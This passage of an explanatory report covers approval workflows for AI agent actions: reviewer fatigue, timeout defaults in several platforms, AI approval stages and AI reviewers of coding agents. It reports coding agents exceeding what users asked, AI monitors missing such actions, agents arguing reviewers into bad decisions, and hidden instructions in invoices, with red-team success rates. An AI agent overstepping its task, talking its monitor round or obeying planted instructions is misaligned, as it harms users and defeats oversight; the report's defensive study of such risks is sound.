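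*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the tradeoff between reviewing more actions and keeping the reviewer reliable, using 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, called its capacity, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

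That result assumes that reviewers tire in this way. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives the assumption some support, although they started at 17%, far from perfect. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. A fraudster could similarly send dozens of small, slightly odd invoices before the fraudulent one. A cap on requests from one supplier would make this harder.

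There is a little evidence beyond simulation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which selecting cases for human attention improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It cautions that the gain might not hold in other settings.

### Standing approvals

Standing approvals, which let routine actions through without a new request, also reduce the manager's load. AWS recommends excluding higher-risk actions from them or requiring someone to reconfirm the approval at set intervals. It also recommends that companies be able to audit and revoke each standing approval.

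When people set their own rules, they often make them broad. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share with rules for a whole script interpreter, such as Python, at 43%. Such a rule allows nearly anything, because an agent can write a Python script to do it.

Yan tested standing rules by having one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, against about 60% for people who approved every action individually. Careless "allow" rules were mostly not the cause, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the other group. The reason is unclear, but having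 set the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group separately instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed.

The study gives reason to doubt broad categories, but it doesn't test the narrow patterns that AWS recommends, such as the pre-approved payments to unchanged bank accounts suggested earlier. A company could restrict those payments further by limiting each approval to one supplier and having it expire after three months.

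The software shouldn't infer such approvals from the manager's past clicks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the software stopped requesting approval after 50 quick clicks, it could permanently allow actions that the manager approved only because they were tired.

### Planted test requests

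A company can measure its own catch rate by adding fake bad requests to the queue, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. A company can't get the catch rate from its approval rate alone. There is little evidence on whether such tests make business approvers more careful.

Measuring a manager's catch rate reliably takes many tests. If a manager catches 6 of 10 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. With 30 of 50, the range narrows to about 45% to 74%. At two tests a week, testing one manager 50 times takes almost six months, so a company would get a useful figure sooner by pooling results across a team.

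Test requests should resemble real fraud, including cases where only the date of the account change reveals it. The workflow must block the planted payment even if a manager approves it. The fake invoice can also use a bank account the company owns, so the money doesn't go to a stranger if the block fails. Managers should know that tests exist. When a manager misses one, the company should first review the request and the manager's workload. If it punishes misses immediately, managers may start rejecting anything unusual.

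### Decision times

Very fast approvals are a warning sign. A manager who approves a payment to a new bank account in four seconds hasn't phoned anyone to verify the account. But speed is generally a poor measure of quality. In the Hossain study, the group with the best display was faster than the group with the event log and approved fewer bad requests.

In asynchronous approvals, the time between request and answer is mostly waiting, so it doesn't show how long the review took. In *Habituation at the Gate*, that time grew several-fold while reviewers commented less. A manager who answers Friday's request on Monday may have spent three days or ten seconds on it, and the timestamps would be the same. The approval application should also record when the manager opened the request and whether they opened the evidence.

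AWS advises companies to check periodically for patterns that suggest fatigue, but gives no threshold. A company that also plants test requests can work out its own. If managers who answer in under 20 seconds miss most of the tests and slower managers don't, 20 seconds is a sensible threshold for investigating. Managers who know about the threshold can leave the page open while they do something else, so the company should keep testing.

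## What happens when nobody answers

An approver may be on vacation, or the request may be sitting in a spam folder. When the time allowed for an answer runs out, the software still has to do something with the pending action. What it does is the default outcome, and there are four possibilities:

| Default outcome | What can go wrong | An action it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Necessary work doesn't happen | The $7,200 payment to a new bank account |
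| Approve | A harmful action goes ahead unchecked | Posting a routine status update |
| Escalate to someone else | The new approver knows less, or is also away | The late $640 refund |
| Keep waiting | People forget the request, or its facts go out of date | A budget request for next year's equipment |

AWS recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. That makes sense for payments, because the company can send a blocked payment tomorrow but may never recover one that went to a fraudster. Escalation only postpones the choice, because the second approver may not answer either, so the chain has to end in one of the other three outcomes. Companies often end up waiting indefinitely because nobody set a deadline.

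### When blocking is dangerous

Suppose a security agent finds at 2 a.m. on Saturday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the company's website. It requests approval to install the fix, but the engineer on call doesn't answer. If the software blocks the fix until someone approves it, the attackers may be able to keep exploiting the flaw until Monday.

In a factory example from HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for an industrial agent platform, an agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software rejects the request and the line keeps running. Requiring approval is understandable because stopping a line is expensive. But if the failed check was for contamination in food, rejecting the request is more dangerous than stopping the line.

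A rough comparison helps here. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is bad, *H* the harm if it is, *c* the hourly cost of delaying a good action, and *d* the expected delay in hours. Going ahead without an answer costs less on average when:

```
p × H  <  (1 − p) × c × d

Supplier payment   0.01 × 7,200  = 72       0.99 × 0.20 × 72   = about 14
Security fix       0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500    0.95 × 2,000 × 50  = 95,000
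```

With these invented figures, the company should block the payment and install the fix. But a rule of installing any fix after a short silence would also help an attacker who can forge a security alert at 2 a.m. The company would do better to agree in advance on a small step that is easy to undo, such as taking the website offline. The software can take that step at once and keep phoning people about the fix.

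### An example with 500 requests

Suppose a company sends 500 approval requests a month, and half of them get an answer within four hours. Assume also that response times are exponential, which means that an open request has the same chance of an answer in the next hour (about 16%) however long it has already waited. The number still open then halves every four hours:

```
after  4 hours    500 × 0.5       = 250
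after  8 hours    500 × 0.5^2     = 125
after 24 hours    500 × 0.5^6     = about 8
after 72 hours    500 × 0.5^18    = about 0.002
```

If 1% of requests are bad and approvers answer those no faster or slower than the rest, the defaults compare like this:

| Default | Deadline of 8 hours | Deadline of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops 125 requests, about 124 of them legitimate | Stops 8, nearly all legitimate |
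| Approve | Releases 125 unchecked, with about 1.25 bad ones a month | Releases 8 unchecked, with about one bad one a year |
| Escalate | Sends 125 to a backup approver | Sends 8 to a backup approver |
| Keep waiting | Leaves 125 open, falling to 8 by the next day | Leaves 8 open |

If an approver catches 60% of bad requests and each bad request is a $7,200 fraud, automatically approving requests that nobody answers within eight hours costs about $5,400 a month in frauds that a review would have stopped. Extending the deadline to 24 hours cuts that cost to a sixteenth. If unanswered requests are blocked instead, the extension also cuts the number of legitimate requests blocked to a sixteenth, so the length of the deadline can matter as much as the choice between approving and blocking.

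Escalation helps less if the software takes the request away from the first approver. When the backup is equally slow, 31 of the 125 requests are still open eight hours later, the same as without escalation. If either person can answer, only about 8 are still open. It is therefore usually better to leave the first request open, provided the software can handle two answers.

The exponential assumption underestimates how many requests stay open for a long time. If one request in 20 goes to somebody who is away for a week, about 32 are open after 24 hours instead of 8, and 25 are still open after three days. Nearly all of those 25 are assigned to absent people, who won't respond to a reminder either, so the workflow should send these requests to a backup approver.

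If payments go through when nobody answers, a fraudster can also choose when to send a forged invoice, and the best time is the evening before a long holiday. Fraud will then be more common among unanswered requests than among requests overall.

Some products' default deadlines are far too short for this company. By default, Creatio gives a designated approver 60 minutes, then sends the agent a refusal. With a median response time of four hours, it would refuse 420 of the 500 requests. HiveMQ by default waits five minutes and then carries out the action as if a person had approved it, so 493 of the 500 would go ahead before anyone answered.

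HiveMQ has a stricter "Controlled" setting for high-impact actions, which is supposed to execute nothing without explicit approval. But if no timeout action is set, controlled actions also ultimately fall back to the same built-in "Continue". Customers should explicitly set the timeout action to "Reject" and test it by leaving a harmless request unanswered.

### Power Automate's deadline

Microsoft's documents give different figures for how long a Power Automate approval can wait. The list of known issues gives a limit of 28 days, after which the flow fails. The limits page, quoted in *Power Automate's 30-Day Run Limit* (Jones, 2026), gives each run 30 days, including any time spent waiting for approval. A support article about approvals that time out after 28 days puts the enforced timeout at 29.5 days and the end of the run at 30.

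Most likely, 30 days is the hard limit on the run, approvals time out half a day earlier, and 28 days is a cautious planning figure. The support article doesn't explain why customers see failures at 28 days, so makers should plan for failures at that point.

The 30-day period begins when the run starts, not when the approval is requested. If treasury takes ten days to verify a bank account, the finance manager has about 18 days left. According to Jones, moving the second approval into a child flow doesn't give the waiting parent flow more time.

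When the limit passes, no payment goes out, but the clerk may not find out why. Microsoft keeps a run's history for only about 30 days, so the evidence can disappear around the time the run fails. The request stays open after the flow has failed. Timed-out approvals used to disappear, and anyone who answered late got an error message, according to an older Microsoft page quoted in SharePains' *Microsoft Flow this is the limit* (2018). A maker who relies on advice from that time may expect old requests to disappear when they no longer do.

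It is better to set a shorter deadline. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Auto-Approvals with a Human-in-the-Loop Flow*, describes how:

1. In the approval step's settings, enter a timeout such as `P3D`, which means three days.
2. Add a branch after the approval, and open its "Configure run after" setting.
3. Tick "has timed out" and clear "is successful", so that the branch runs only when nobody has answered.
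4. In that branch, send a new request to a backup approver and log the timeout.

For purchase approvals, Jones suggests a reminder after two business days, escalation after four and expiry after seven. The request then gets a visible "Expired" status, and somebody can restart it. Both the timeout and the branch that handles it need testing with a deadline of a few minutes, because the first real timeout may come months after the person who built the workflow has moved on.

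The maker's own timeout doesn't remove the old request from the approver's list either. HubSite 365's *Power Automate* (2026) summarizes a Microsoft demonstration of a flow that finds the request in the Approvals table in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, and marks it as complete, canceled and inactive. Setting the status to "Expired" instead may not work reliably. The flow should search by approval ID, because two invoices from one supplier can produce requests with the same title. The cleanup typically needs a premium license. It also needs periodic retesting, because Microsoft's platform updates have sometimes broken this kind of direct change.

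Microsoft is less clear about timeouts for Copilot Studio's newer steps, multistage approvals and requests for information. It lists no timeout among the inputs for either, although a multistage approval can be canceled. Bertram says the 30-day limit applies to both. A multistage approval can also stall before anyone sees it, because its AI stages stop if the company runs out of Copilot Credits, which pay for the model. A separate flow that checks for old requests every morning would catch requests stuck for either reason.

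If the reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline in Microsoft's email, the computer-use run stops, but the agent's earlier clicks stay in effect. If the agent had already saved half of a supplier's new details, the record would stay half updated. The website may also log the agent out long before the deadline, so a maker should test what the agent does when a "Yes" arrives after several hours.

### Two clocks in Step Functions

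According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, a state that needs a callback token waits until the run reaches its one-year limit unless the developer sets a deadline. An unanswered request to approve a payment effectively blocks it, but the supplier might not find out for a year.

The developer can set two time limits. `TimeoutSeconds` is the longest the state may wait in total, and `HeartbeatSeconds` is the longest it may go without a signal that somebody or something is still working on the task. According to AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat*, each signal resets the heartbeat limit but does not extend the total wait.

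For a human approval, the approval application should send the heartbeats, perhaps every five minutes while the request is in the manager's queue. The step then times out within minutes if the application crashes, but a slow manager still has until the longer timeout to answer. If the application sends no heartbeats, `HeartbeatSeconds` becomes the manager's deadline. A developer who copied AWS's example value of 600 would then give the manager ten minutes to answer.

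A state for the supplier payment could look like this, leaving out the message itself:

```
"WaitForManager": {
  "Type": "Task",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:states:::sqs:sendMessage.waitForTaskToken",
  "TimeoutSeconds": 86400,
  "HeartbeatSeconds": 900,
  "Catch": [{
    "ErrorEquals": ["States.Timeout"],
    "Next": "AskBackupApprover"
  }],
  "Next": "CheckAccountAgain"
}
```

The manager has 24 hours. If either time limit expires, the state fails with the error `States.Timeout`, and the `Catch` branch sends the request to a backup approver. Without that branch, the run fails.

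The branch should name this error rather than use `States.ALL`, which catches every error. If the application reports rejections through SendTaskFailure, as suggested earlier, `States.ALL` would send the backup approver any payment the manager had rejected, and the backup approver might approve it.

### Clocks in agent sessions

With Bedrock Agents, the calling application has to set any deadline for the approver. The only built-in time limit is the session's idle timeout, set by `idleSessionTtlInSeconds`. When it expires, Bedrock deletes the session's data, according to AWS's documentation, so the application needs its own copy of the pending call.

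Agents that keep running while they wait are subject to the eight-hour session limit described earlier, which AWS lists as a default. In the example with 500 requests, 125 approvals would take longer than that.

### Deadlines in ServiceNow and Salesforce

In ServiceNow, the maker should test which state the approval step returns when its due date passes. A condition that checks for "Approved", as recommended earlier, is safe if the step returns any other state.

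In Salesforce, the furniture shop should set its own deadline for refunds. A daily job could look for refund requests older than two days, remind the manager, and move the request to another manager on the third day. The customer should hear about the delay, because the agent last told them that the request had gone to a manager. If the approval locks the record, staff may be unable to correct the request while it waits, so somebody needs the right to cancel it.

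### Approvals that outlast a run

Some decisions can reasonably take longer than 30 days. For these, the request has to exist outside the run. Microsoft described the solution in an old release note, Microsoft's *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* (the earlier name for Dataverse), and Matthew Devaney's *Extend A Power Automate Approval Over The 30 Day Limit* builds it for equipment budgets at a manufacturer:

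1. The first flow starts when someone adds a budget request to a list. It creates the approval without waiting for it, saves the approval's ID next to the budget request, and ends.
2. The approval stays in Dataverse until somebody answers, with no run waiting.
3. The answer changes the approval's status to "Completed", which starts the second flow. That flow finds the budget request with the matching ID and records the outcome.

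For a payment, the second flow would recheck the facts before paying, as described earlier.

Bertram suggests having the second flow collect the answer with the "Wait for an approval" step instead. But that flow has its own 30-day limit, and it is more likely to get stuck on an early answer, as described earlier, because one flow creates the approval and another waits for it. Microsoft suggests changing the approval's status in Dataverse before the wait begins. Starting the second flow when the answer arrives avoids both the 30-day limit and the risk of getting stuck.

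Even Devaney's version has a gap of a few seconds, because the first flow creates the approval before adding the label that the second flow looks for. If a manager answered during that gap, the status would change before the label was there, and the second flow would presumably never start. Devaney also identifies "Completed" by a numeric code. Jones warns against copying such codes from old posts because Microsoft can change them. If it did, answers would stop having any effect, and there would be no failed run to alert anyone.

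Jones therefore recommends a scheduled flow that looks for stuck or inconsistent requests. Here it would look for completed approvals whose budget request still has the status "Submitted". Such a flow is worth building even if the workflow is carefully designed, because it catches faults that nobody predicted.

Blindly starting a new copy of the flow every 29 days is a poor alternative because each copy could send the manager another request, and nothing would link the answers.

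### Late and duplicate answers

An approver can answer after the deadline, press a button twice, or answer a request that someone else has already settled. In each case, Step Functions rejects the late or repeated answer with a `TaskTimedOut` error, which according to AWS's *SendTaskSuccess* means that the token has expired or the task has already closed. If the workflow retries the waiting state after a timeout, it issues a new token, so the buttons in the old email don't work.

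This protects the workflow, but the approval application has to show the manager what happened. If it hides the error and displays "Thank you", the manager will think the supplier is getting paid.

An application should handle late approvals and late rejections differently. If the manager approves a blocked payment two days after the deadline, the application should offer to create a new request with current information. If the payment went out by default and the manager then rejects it, someone should phone the bank immediately. The application therefore shouldn't discard every late answer, because a late rejection may be the only warning the company gets.

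Escalation makes duplicates more common, because two people can have open requests for the same payment. The company's own record of the request should therefore decide which answer counts:

```
If the status is Pending:
     change it to Approved or Rejected, in one step
     close the other request
Otherwise:
     leave the status alone
     if the new answer is a rejection and the action
     has started, alert someone
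```

"In one step" means the database makes the change only if the status is still "Pending" at that moment. Otherwise, two runs could both read "Pending", and the later one could overwrite a rejection with an approval. The version number Jones suggests adding to each record serves the same purpose, because a run can update the record only if the number hasn't changed since the run read it.

### Attempting an action twice

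Even when the approver answers only once, a resumed workflow may attempt the same payment twice if, for example, the bank's confirmation got lost. Marking the call as started, as in the earlier procedure, prevents a second payment, but someone then has to phone the bank. A better solution is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Some actions, such as setting a customer's credit limit to $500, are already idempotent, but raising the limit by $100 isn't.

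A payment can be made idempotent if the payment system accepts a unique key with each order. Jones suggests building the key from the process, the stage and the action, for example `INV-7731-manager-pay`. If the workflow sends the same order again, the system matches the key and returns the first result without paying again. The key has to stay the same on every attempt, so the workflow should save it before the first attempt. If the payment system doesn't support such keys, the workflow should look up the payment before retrying, and stop if the result is unclear.

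AWS's *Best practices for Step Functions* recommends Standard workflows for human approvals and payments. The cheaper Express workflows may run a step more than once, which is acceptable for updating an inventory count but not for sending money.

### Does silence count as consent?

The case against treating silence as approval is that silence carries very little information. A manager who read the request and had no objection looks the same as one who never received it. In Power Automate, a notification email marked "Failed" never reached the approver, and one marked "Sent" may still have gone to spam. Treating silence as approval also gives busy managers a reason not to answer, because ignoring a request takes less effort than approving it and has the same result. If a payment approved this way turns out to be fraudulent, nobody will have made the decision to send it.

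Some processes still go ahead when nobody answers. HiveMQ suggests a short timeout followed by "Continue" for agents that work overnight, but only for actions that can tolerate running without approval. Bertram allows low-risk requests to resolve automatically if the company has accepted and documented that outcome. The argument for this is that delay also causes problems, and that human approval sometimes adds little, as when a manager approves 97% of requests in a few seconds.

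An objection period can still stop many bad requests. In the example above, 75% of requests get an answer within eight hours. If approvers catch 60% of the bad requests they review, they still catch 45% of all bad requests when unanswered ones are released after eight hours. With a 24-hour period they catch 59%, almost as many as if every request waited for an answer. These figures assume that bad requests arrive at random times. Fraudsters can choose when to send theirs, so the figures are more reliable for honest mistakes than for fraud.

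A company can decide what a timeout should do by considering whether it would allow the action with no approver at all. If so, the objection period is a useful extra check, and silence can reasonably release the action. If not, as with a payment to a new bank account, an unanswered email shouldn't be enough to release it. Either way, the company should log that a rule released or blocked the action after a set time. HiveMQ recommends rejecting on timeout for actions that need a recorded human decision, reasoning that the timeout then leaves a refusal on record. But nobody refused anything, so a manager who later reads "Rejected" on an invoice may assume that a colleague found something wrong with it.

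## When an AI model is the approver

A company that doesn't want requests to wait for a busy manager can let a language model decide instead. In Copilot Studio, the maker adds an AI stage to a multistage approval, and the model approves or rejects the request. Microsoft says this can cut decision times from days to seconds, even outside business hours.

### Setting up an AI stage

The maker writes the criteria as instructions in plain language. One of Microsoft's examples is to reject an expense if it exceeds $500 or has no receipt. The maker can also supply text, documents, images and company policies for the model to read. The maker then picks the model and tests the stage on sample files. For each request, the stage returns "Approve" or "Reject" with a written rationale.

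An AI model can catch problems that a fixed rule would miss because it can interpret text. For example, it can flag a "client dinner" whose receipt comes from a toy shop, while a rule might only compare the amount with $500.

Many approval criteria don't need a model, though. Inogic's *Automating Training Request Approvals Using AI in Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) describes an approval process for training courses with one AI stage and no human stage. The model approves a course if it costs $1,000 or less, starts after the purchase date and has all the required details. Ordinary code can check all three and would give the same answer every time.

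Microsoft's advice on choosing a model is inconsistent. Its guide recommends o3 over GPT-4.1 for approvals, while its *FAQ for AI Approvals* calls GPT-4.1 ideal for most approvals and says o3 is slower. Accuracy should matter more than speed, because a few extra seconds hardly matter when a manager might take days to answer. Both models date from spring 2025, and a company can use a newer one from Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

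Importing a tested flow into another environment doesn't copy the approval, which the maker has to rebuild by hand. A mistake in the rebuilt instructions could change which claims the company pays, so the tests are worth repeating after every import.

### What happens after the model decides

Unless the maker changes the routing, an AI stage works like this:

| Result | What happens next |
|---|---|
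| Approve | The request moves to the next stage |
| Reject | The approval process ends as rejected |
| No decision ("Analysis failed") | The request moves to the next stage |

The model only screens the request if a manager reviews it next, but its approval is final if no stage follows. In Inogic's example, the flow then marks the training request as approved. In a payment flow, the next step would be the payment.

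A rejection ends the request without a human decision. The employee who filed it learns the outcome only if the maker added a notification, and can appeal only if the company has set up a way to do so outside the flow.

The default for undecided requests is sensible if a person reviews them next. Microsoft gives the example of a $400 meal when the instructions approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300. Blurry photos and password-protected files can also leave a request undecided. Microsoft doesn't explain what happens to an undecided request when no stage follows. Since a request that passes its last stage is normally approved, an unreadable invoice might be approved too. A maker can test this by running the $400 example through an approval with a single AI stage.

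Even with a human stage, the manager may not realize that the model failed, because undecided requests arrive by the same route as approved ones. The maker could send undecided requests to a separate stage titled "The AI could not decide". That stage needs a different approver, since a flow fails if the same person is in two stages.

An AI stage also can't request anything, so if a receipt is missing, the model has to reject the claim or fail to decide. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work together on office tasks, the approval agent can approve or reject, but it can also report that documents are missing, that someone else has to approve first, or that no rule covers the request. A maker could get similar answers in Copilot Studio from an agent node, which Itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice presents as an alternative to routing work to a person. The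 maker would have to write a branch for every possible answer.

### The expense example in numbers

In Microsoft's expense example, described earlier, a model screens every claim, and a condition then sends the claims it approved to a manager if they are above $5,000. Smaller claims that the model approves get final approval without a person seeing them. No person sees the claims the model rejects, whatever their size.

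Suppose employees file 900 claims of $5,000 or less, and 2% of them are improper. Suppose also that the model approves 10% of the improper claims and rejects 5% of the proper ones. (These rates are assumptions, not measurements.)

| | Improper claims (18) | Proper claims (882) |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves, company pays | about 2 | about 838 |
| Model rejects, request ends | about 16 | about 44 |

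The company pays only about two claims it shouldn't have paid. But it also rejects about 44 valid claims, so almost three in four of the model's rejections are mistakes. A model can correctly approve 95% of valid claims and still be wrong in most of its rejections, because valid claims far outnumber invalid ones.

The maker can change the default and send the roughly 60 rejected claims to a person. Reviewing them takes about five hours at five minutes each. If the reviewer catches 60% of the improper claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, the company rejects only about two valid claims instead of 44. It also pays about eight improper claims instead of two, because the reviewer approves some that the model had rejected. This is probably a good trade for ordinary travel expenses.

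Undecided claims are a bigger worry. Microsoft says that both undecided and approved claims "continue to the next stage", and in this example approved claims go to the $5,000 condition. The condition can test only inputs from the flow, so it presumably can't test whether the model approved the claim or failed to decide. If undecided claims take the same route, the company would pay a $400 claim with an unreadable receipt without approval from a model or a person. An employee who noticed this could get any small claim paid by blurring the photo of the receipt.

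### Who is in control

With the default settings, the only human in control of the final outcome is the maker, who decides in advance which requests a person will see. Microsoft's announcement says more broadly that "humans stay in control of the final outcome", and its guide says that the routing options ensure this. Another Microsoft notice, copied by the IT company Itelio, says more accurately that makers decide whether approvals are automatic or humans can veto them. The notice also announced the full release of AI approvals for October 2025, but Microsoft then postponed it without giving a new date.

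The guide recommends making sure that sensitive requests, including financial transactions, reach a human stage. Yet in its own example, expenses of up to $5,000 are paid without one. Similarly, the FAQ says Microsoft didn't design the system for decisions that affect people's finances, but lists expense claims and invoices as intended uses. Its examples of high-stakes decisions are insurance claims and loans, so Microsoft probably means decisions that could seriously harm someone, not every payment.

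The company should follow the guide's warning for the $7,200 supplier payment, regardless of what an auditor would accept. The FAQ describes invoice approval as matching the amount to a purchase order and checking that the documents are there. This invoice passes both checks. A model would detect the new bank account only if the flow supplied the date of the change and the instructions covered such changes, and even then it couldn't phone the supplier.

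### How well AI reviewers catch bad actions

The best measurements of AI reviewers come from studies of coding agents. In the study where Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the approval prompts, its AI reviewer blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 planted commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked only six that the reviewer had allowed. Blocking every command that either of them objected to would therefore have caught 89.6%, only slightly more than the reviewer caught alone. The testers' performance also fell during a session, while the reviewer's stayed flat.

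The reviewing model did somewhat worse on actions that an agent had really attempted. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its coding agent went beyond what an employee had asked for, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

That low false-alarm rate comes with more missed bad actions. The reviewer runs a quick filter, then takes a slower look at whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower step clears most of those false alarms but also lets through some bad actions the filter caught. A maker faces the same tradeoff when writing an AI stage's instructions, and strict instructions make more sense if a person reviews the rejections.

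In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. An AI approval stage could make the same mistake by treating a manager's "looks fine" email about one invoice as approval of another.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 of the agent's actions. The reviewer checked the 720 that reached outside a restricted workspace and refused seven. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped.

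Both companies sell these reviewers, and neither tested them on payments or expense claims. Unlike a command that deletes a database, a false invoice may contain nothing that a reader could recognize as wrong, so the 89% figure probably doesn't apply to fraud.

### Close calls and past decisions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested models on requests much closer to those in an approval queue. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules and Best Buy's returns policy, and wrote 310 requests meant to be borderline. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times. On 65 of them, about one in five, it approved in some tries and denied in others.

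The researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. Microsoft instead recommends a low "temperature", which makes a model more likely to repeat its answer to an identical request. This helps with consistency, but the repeated answer to a borderline request may still be wrong, and the maker no longer sees the varying answers that would show it was borderline. During testing, the maker could run borderline samples several times at a higher temperature, if the model allows it, to see which kinds of request should go to a person.

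The main experiment tested how the model's decisions change when it also sees three similar past cases. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund. An update had removed the multiplayer mode that the store advertised. The model approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases ended in "DENY". Changing only those three words to "APPROVE" led it to approve the refund in all six.

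Across the 65 close calls, switching the decisions recorded in past cases that were near-copies of the request raised approval by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate run, the effect on DeepSeek fell from 43 points to 9 when the cases were copied from a different request under the same policy.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 percentage points lower when the past cases shown deserved approval than when they deserved denial, possibly because a borderline request looks weaker beside strong ones. This drop didn't make the model more accurate overall, since it was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved (25 points) as for those they would have denied (23 points).

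An AI stage can take company documents as input, so a maker might upload last year's decisions to keep the model consistent. The study suggests the model would also repeat last year's mistakes. A fraudster whose first false claim got through could send a near-copy, and the record of the first approval would make the model more likely to approve it. It is safer to give the model the written policy and leave out past decisions unless someone has checked them.

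### Two models can make the same mistake

A maker might add a second AI stage to catch the errors of the first. If each stage passes 10% of improper claims and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But models tend to fail on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the errors of two AI stages were as closely related, about 8% of improper claims would get past both:

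```
Independent errors     0.1 × 0.1                       = 1%
Correlation of 0.77    0.1 × 0.1 + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9    = about 8%
```

In the example with 900 claims, the second stage would stop fewer than 0.5 improper claims on average. It would also reject about ten more valid claims if wrong rejections were correlated to the same degree. The exact figures may not apply, because approving claims is a different task from forecasting.

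A vote among many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice legal test to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

It is less clear whether combining models from different companies works better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which would favor mixing vendors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. The difference may come from the tasks or from the newer models in the 2026 paper. *Correlated Errors* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI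 Oversight* (2025) both found that better models make more similar mistakes, so the benefit of mixing vendors may be shrinking. Changing the type of judge doesn't seem to help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for scoring and found that both types made errors in the same places.

An AI approver can make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. If the agent misreads a smudged 1 on an invoice as a 7, a similar model reviewing the invoice may well misread it too. Trębacz and colleagues still see a benefit in separating the two roles, because the agent is under pressure to finish its task and the reviewer isn't. That helps when the agent proposes a bad action in order to finish, but not when both models misread the same digit. Ordinary code that compares the amount with the purchase order would catch that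 error.

The second AI stage in Microsoft's expense example is more useful than these figures suggest, because it checks the budget instead of repeating the screening.

### When the document argues for its own approval

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removes the content because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the reviewer did worse on the actions that went too far.

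An AI stage can't have this protection because it has to read the claim or invoice, and the person who wants the money often wrote it. According to Microsoft's FAQ, documents and images can contain hidden instructions that override the maker's, and the service scans for such attacks.

Defenses against hidden instructions have improved. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents with AI reviewers. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's reviewer. The attackers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model, so the results may not reflect what a determined attacker could achieve against the newer Claude models.

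A false statement is harder to filter than a hidden instruction. The forged invoice mentioned earlier falsely states that treasury has already verified the new account, but it contains no instruction for a filter to detect. A human approver might believe the statement too, but could phone treasury to check.

AWS says that a model that has read the untrusted content shouldn't have the final say on risk, and this rule fits the problem well. AWS wrote it for deciding which requests need human approval, and an AI stage makes that decision when no human stage follows it. Microsoft's example partly follows the rule because fixed logic sends claims above $5,000 to a manager, but that logic tests only the amount.

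A stricter design would let ordinary code decide which requests may skip human approval. For invoices, the code could apply the conditions suggested earlier for pre-approved payments, including an unchanged bank account. The model would read the documents and could send any request to a person, but it could approve only those the code had allowed to skip one. A fraudster who persuaded the model would gain much less, because the code would still hold a payment to a new bank account for a person to approve.

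### The case for letting the model decide

A model doesn't get tired, and without an AI stage the reviewer is often a tired manager. Reading 900 expense claims for 90 seconds each takes more than 22 hours. If a manager rushed through them and caught 20% of the 18 improper claims, the company would pay about 14 of them, compared with two under the assumed model. Microsoft also says that faster invoice approvals can earn early-payment discounts and avoid late fees.

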